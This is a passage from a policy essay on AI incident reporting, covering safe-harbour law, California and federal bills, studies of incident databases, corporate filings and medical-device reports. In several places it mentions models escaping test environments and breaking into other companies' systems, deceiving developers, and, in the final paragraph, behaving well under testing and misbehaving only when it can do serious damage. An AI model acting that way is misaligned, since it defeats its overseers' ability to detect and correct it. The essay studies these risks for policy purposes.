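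Leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found its implementation unclear. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, treats sharing among companies, reporting to government and responding to an emergency as distinct tasks, each needing a precise scope. Separating them makes sense because a warning to competitors has to arrive quickly and a report to a regulator has to be complete, but this does not mean that sharing among companies should remain voluntary.

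### Safe harbours and the people harmed

As McGregor warned, an honest report can help an injured person sue the company. Hoefer notes that it could also help a regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. Bonta's lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise their clients to write as little as possible.

A safe harbour is a legal protection that a company receives in return for reporting. Whether it is a good idea depends on what it protects. Imagine that an agent deletes a customer's records, and that the developer's report mentions an engineer who had warned about the risk in March. The customer's position would differ a great deal under three kinds of safe harbour:

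| The law protects the company by | The customer |
|---|---|
| keeping the report itself out of court | can still sue and can use the engineer's original email, if her lawyers obtain it |
| reducing the regulator's fine for a prompt report | can still sue and can use the report |
| barring lawsuits over anything it reports | gets nothing |

The first two would remove some of the fear without shifting the burden to the customer. The third would let a company escape liability by reporting an incident, and it would gain more by reporting a worse one. Critics who say that safe harbours shield companies are right about the third kind, but much less so about the second.

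Since 2005, a US federal law has kept the safety analyses that hospitals send to approved organisations out of most court cases, while patients can still obtain their medical records. Hospitals and patients have fought in court over which documents the law protects, so a similar law for AI would need to state explicitly that logs and ordinary emails stay available. GovAI recommends only a pilot, which is sensible because little is known about whether such protection would lead AI companies to report more.

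The Cruise case suggests that any safe harbour should depend on a complete report and end if the company knowingly leaves something out. Cruise filed on time and would have looked cooperative, so protection without this limit would reward the behaviour that regulators most need to deter. Employees can help expose omissions, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

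### Bills in California and Congress

California may be the first to change its rules. On 18 November, Governor Newsom's administration recommended broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justifies these recommendations with dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

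In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The bill would also make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents as a category, which is the more important change. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, where the known harm was to computer systems. Legislators can take up the bill when they return in January.

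In Congress, none of the three main proposals on frontier AI had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

| Proposal | Main feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
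| MONITOR Act | government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

The FRONTIER Act, as first introduced, also included serious-incident reporting, according to RadarFirst, a software vendor. Unlike a safe harbour, the liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would discourage reporting, because a company that reported an escape would be supplying evidence against itself. The rule would also give a victim such as Hugging Face a clear claim to compensation. A legislator who wants both reporting and compensation could combine the rule with lower fines for prompt reports and let evaluators inside the company check that the reports are complete. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, too late for the next round of incidents.

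### Models below the frontier

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the three federal proposals all concern the most powerful models. Matias and Zhang argue that this leaves out much of the risk, because the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor guide to what people will connect it to. A weaker model that can browse the web, run programs and make payments may do more damage than a stronger one that only answers questions. They want lawmakers to consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it.

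Matias and Zhang's most worrying example is a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers, who showed that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't see what people do with their copies, so a law that requires only the developer to report would miss such incidents. Matias and Zhang therefore want the duty to extend to the other companies in the supply chain, such as those that host a model or build products on it. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some of those involved a reason to avoid reporting, and they propose systems that make reporting less burdensome and stronger rules on conflicts of interest.

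Several failures described earlier also support their case. SB 53 would not have required a report on Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning", Epic's missed sepsis cases or the lender's postcode penalty, because none of these systems is nearly as large as a frontier model. Most people are more likely to encounter this kind of software than an agent that has escaped from a laboratory. The EU's Article 73 was written for this kind of software, so its postponement matters more than it may appear. If the lender discovered its postcode penalty now, the AI Act would not require it to tell anyone.

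Requiring reports on every system and every failure also has drawbacks. A small firm can't afford the staff that OpenAI can, and an agency that received a report about every chatbot mistake might overlook the serious ones. These are good reasons to set the reporting threshold by the harm done, as the EU does, and to use shorter forms for minor events, but weaker reasons to exempt a system because it was cheap to train.

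Someone also has to decide who reports a failure when a hospital uses one company's product built on another company's model. More than 400 people discussed such questions at a NIST workshop in May 2026. The agency's workshop report, announced in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users as future work.

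## Has recording incidents made AI safer?

Lawmakers who require companies to report AI failures hope the reports will prevent later failures. There appears to be no study showing that recording incidents has reduced harm from AI. Recording may still help, since the records are too patchy to show a reduction even if one occurred.

Recording incidents can reduce harm only if somebody finds patterns in the records and developers, companies or governments act on them. There is fairly good evidence that the records reveal patterns, but much less that anyone acts on them.

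### What developers overlook

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, compared the risks that developers write about with the harms that occur. In July 2024 they collected about 461,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the standard template blank. The rest mentioned risks 37,401 times, often in copied text. Rao and colleagues sorted these mentions into seven categories. They did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database and used 967 risks that MIT researchers had already sorted from academic and industry publications. Five of the categories show how much the sources differ:

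| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Over-reliance and loss of autonomy | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical faults, which together account for about half of the recorded incidents, so those concerns are well founded. But malicious use is more than five times as common among the incidents as among the risks developers described. Most of it is fraud and targeted manipulation. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

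A language model did most of the sorting. Rao and colleagues found that it matched human labels 83% of the time, and many of its errors involved malicious use or misinformation. The difference between 17% and 22% may therefore mean little, but the 4% is too low for sorting errors to explain. News coverage could explain some of it, because a deepfake scam makes a better story than a model that performs badly in one dialect. The 4% for social and economic harm also doesn't show that researchers worry too much about such harm, because it builds up slowly and rarely makes the news.

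Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied developers who build products on models trained by others. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86, and labelled 874 recorded incidents with the concerns that came up in the interviews. Malicious use appeared in 27.7% of the incidents, but only five of the 16 interviewed developers mentioned it. Irresponsible or unintended use appeared in 30.9%, and only six mentioned it. Gao and colleagues conclude that developers give misuse too little attention.

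Their survey supports this less well. Irresponsible use scored lowest for importance, but still got 4.21 out of 5. Malicious use scored 4.35, slightly above the reliability problems that appeared in half of the incidents. Faults in the fine-tuning data scored highest, at 4.56, but appeared in only 7.6% of incidents. Developers may still be right to worry about these faults, because a journalist who quotes a chatbot's insult can't see the training examples behind it.

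### Whether developers use the records

Both studies show that researchers can learn from counting incidents. But comparing developers' concerns with incident records does not show whether developers read the records, and there is little evidence that they do. Between 2022 and 2024, while the AI Incident Database was growing, the share of model cards with a section on risks fell from 17% to 14%. Malicious use quadrupled as a share of the risks over the same period, but Rao and colleagues think this probably reflects the spread of models that handle images and sound as well as text.

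*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lists some earlier uses of the database. Researchers have used small groups of incidents to classify software bugs, monitoring failures and security threats. Others tried the database in an undergraduate machine learning course and found that it improved students' understanding of AI harms and made the problem seem more urgent. Researchers have also built tools that show developers related incidents while they plan a product. These uses are sensible, but they don't show that any company changed a product as a result.

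News stories seldom explain a failure well enough for an engineer to prevent the next one. But the researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from accounts of the Uber crash in Tempe, including problems with Uber's organisation as well as its technology. He could do this because government investigators had published their findings, which is rare for incidents in the database.

The clearest case of developers learning from another company's failure is still the Hugging Face breach, which they heard about through publicity rather than from an incident database.

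### Official responses

Since 2023, the editors of the AI Incident Database have tagged official responses from the organisations that built or used the system involved in an incident. They hoped companies would supply the technical details missing from the news. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found tagged responses for 48 of them, in 163 reports. Only five of those reports were statements an organisation had volunteered. The others quoted answers that journalists or regulators had asked for, or described the reactions of victims, parents and politicians.

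Even in the five statements, the organisations did not explain what they would do differently. Microsoft, for example, published a blog post about learning from the experience after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, likewise finds that AI developers and users report too little.

Knowing which company was responsible did not make a response more likely:

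| | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a tagged response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation built and deployed the system | 45% | 33% |
| Neither the developer nor the deployer is known | 9.4% | 29% |

Most incidents in the second row involve deepfakes, and the response usually came from people who wanted new laws. In 2023, fake nude images of students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey. Parents organised, the police investigated, state politicians promised legislation, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on intimate deepfakes. This incident accounts for 21 of the 163 tagged reports. Institutions were responding to angry families and press coverage, and would probably have done the same if the case had never been recorded as an AI incident.

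These percentages are rough because there were only 48 incidents and a few editors decided what to tag. Still, the cases suggest that outside pressure matters, since large technology companies that harmed their own users tended to respond seriously only if a regulator or existing law forced them to.

*Gender Shades* offers stronger evidence that publicity can change a product, because Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found much lower error rates at all three companies. An incident database has no repeat test, so a record can show that a company apologised but not whether its software improved.

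### Four incidents in 307

Investors might also put pressure on companies, if they knew about the incidents. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether incidents appear in the documents that companies listed on American stock exchanges file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They started with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 of them to 21 companies. For each one, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and special reports for the following 12 months:

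| Most specific thing in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A lawsuit or investigation that followed, without clearly identifying the incident | 3 |
| A general warning about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general warnings were often vague. Only 84 of the 278 covered both the type of technology involved and the type of harm it had done.

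Most of the seven disclosed cases had led to a lawsuit or an official investigation, or had cost a lot of money. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million item for restructuring Cruise. Companies made no specific disclosures about the 127 incidents that involved misinformation, harmful content or errors by generative AI.

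The searches probably missed very little. Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the other incidents and found nothing they had overlooked, so by the 3/*n* bound their method missed at most about 7%. The count of seven is less certain. A second reader disagreed with the label on all three cases in the table's second row, and a stricter reading would reduce the count to five.

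These companies did not necessarily break the law. They have to tell investors about events that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one mistranslated post would hardly affect Facebook's profits. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and companies that big can absorb large losses before shareholders are affected. American rules require listed companies to report important cybersecurity incidents on a special form, but there was no equivalent for AI. Anyone who relied on the filings would therefore have learned that AI is risky in general, but almost nothing about what had already gone wrong.

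### Why the records cannot give a rate

It would be simplest to judge tracking by whether AI causes less harm each year, but a count of incidents can't answer that. Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next, while people's use of AI triples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Recorded incidents per billion uses | 100 | 67 |

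The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, so a newspaper could truthfully report an increase and an AI company a decrease.

Even the rate could be misleading. Suppose the press covered 10% of all incidents in the first year but only 5% in the second, perhaps because editors had lost interest. The real totals would then be 1,000 and 4,000, and the real rate would have risen by a third, from 1,000 to about 1,333 per billion uses. Calculating the real rate requires knowing how often people use AI and what share of incidents gets recorded, but nobody counts uses across all products, and the share recorded is unknown.

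The share of incidents that gets recorded also depends on who reports and submits them. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and Richards and colleagues note that almost all the reports come from English-language media. A few editors submit a large part of them. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire with microphones, but this may partly reflect those editors' interests. One frequent contributor told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

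Totals for past years change too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 incidents that editors added between February and April 2026, some of which happened earlier. Our World in Data warns that the yearly figures in its *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* are probably too low and may be revised.

Self-driving cars are the main exception, because researchers can use Waymo's published mileage to calculate a crash rate. A falling rate still wouldn't show that crash reports caused the fall, since Waymo would have improved its software anyway.

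### Failures that no monitor caught

Companies can see failures that never reach the press, but their monitoring has gaps too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. In generative AI services, 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than by automated monitors, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also raised false alarms more often, in 11.0% of cases compared with 3.8%.

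Part of the difference may be temporary. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software. Most of the failures were ordinary technical ones, such as slow responses. Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, 14.5% involved bad output or a faulty content filter. Users often have to report these, because it is much easier to program a monitor to recognise a stopped server than a wrong answer. The records can't include wrong answers that neither a monitor nor a user noticed, so the 38.3% figure may understate how much the monitors miss.

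Hospitals have had the same problem for much longer. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services had reviewers look for harm in Medicare patients' medical records, then checked whether the hospitals' own systems had captured it. In 2012 the inspector general reported that incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harm. In 2025 it reported that hospitals had still failed to capture about half. These figures cover all kinds of patient harm, and the two reviews may not be directly comparable. But staff often missed harm because they didn't think of it as something to report, and this is likely to be worse when an AI tool fails silently, as Epic's sepsis model did.

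### Reports about medical AI

Makers of medical devices have to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for such reports about 823 AI devices and found 943 between 2010 and 2023. Almost two thirds concerned just two products, a system that identifies microbes and an app that measures blood sugar. The reports don't show whether these products are worse than the others, because their makers may report more carefully or have more customers, and there is no data on how often people use each device.

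Many of the reports lack basic facts, and reports about AI devices lack them more often than others:

| Missing information | AI devices | Medical devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the person reporting was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The location matters especially for a trained model, because it may work well in one hospital and badly in another. The form also sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and a model that has become less accurate because the patients have changed fits none of these well. Both reports labelled as deaths described patients whose deaths nobody had linked to the device. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* points out that under-reporting makes it impossible to tell from this database how common any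 type of event is.

Despite these faults, medicine has some of the best evidence connecting reports with action. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices until August 2024, by which time 43 had been recalled. They searched the FDA's reports and the safety notices that manufacturers publish through regulators in 18 European countries:

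| Where the device appears | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA reports and European notices | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| FDA reports only | 36 | 6 | 17% |
| Neither | 826 | 22 | 2.7% |

Devices that appear in both sources were far more likely to be recalled. The reports may have prompted some of those recalls, but a serious fault could also lead to a report and a recall independently. European notices announce corrective action, so some may describe the recall itself. 22 of the 43 recalled devices appear in neither source. Either something else prompted those recalls or Ren and colleagues, who searched by the names of devices and manufacturers, missed the relevant records. They didn't measure whether patients were safer afterwards.

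A proper test would need a count of harm that doesn't depend on the reports, as the inspector general had for hospitals. Otherwise a good reporting law would look like a failure, because reports would rise as soon as companies began to obey it. Researchers could compare similar places with and without a reporting duty, using hospital records or fraud losses to measure harm. Because the EU has delayed its rules, researchers have time to collect figures from before they apply. Chincholikar and Chawla offer their own results as a baseline for what companies disclose.

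### Collection without analysis

Turri and Dzombak criticised AI incident databases in 2023 for lacking the detail that developers need. Sidhu and colleagues cite their work to support the point that collecting incidents does not by itself reduce risk. The evidence so far supports this. Researchers have found useful patterns in the records, but companies rarely explain their failures, and developers can't fix a fault that nobody has identified. McGregor calls the AI Incident Database's accomplishments real but "far from enough".

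Defenders of incident reporting can reply that this is a reason to investigate incidents and require fixes. The Uber crash was unusually instructive because investigators examined it, and in medicine a regulator can press a manufacturer to correct a device or take it off the market. Most AI incidents lead to neither an investigation nor a required fix, so the reply defends a better system than the one that exists. It is still partly persuasive, because investigators have to hear about an incident before they can look into it.

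### Disasters without a warning

Tracking could also come too late, because a record of past harm can't prevent the first disaster of a new kind. Even an accurate record would be of little use to the victims if an AI system helped to kill thousands of people or escaped control irreversibly.

The usual argument for recording incidents is that disasters often follow smaller failures, as TWA's crash near Dulles followed United's near miss. In 2026, models escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems without any known injury, which gave developers and governments a chance to respond before something worse happened. California's SB 53 already covers one kind of warning sign, a model's dangerous deception of its developer, even if nobody has been hurt. But Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike other high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting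 reports of near misses.

Even a good system for reporting near misses can prevent a disaster only if people recognise a precursor and have time to act on it. Both conditions are plausible for AI agents that break into computers or delete data, because such failures have already happened on a smaller scale. They are much less certain for a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test and misbehaves only when it can do serious damage, because it might leave no near misses to report. For such risks, reporting cannot replace checks before release or limits on what a model can access during testing.
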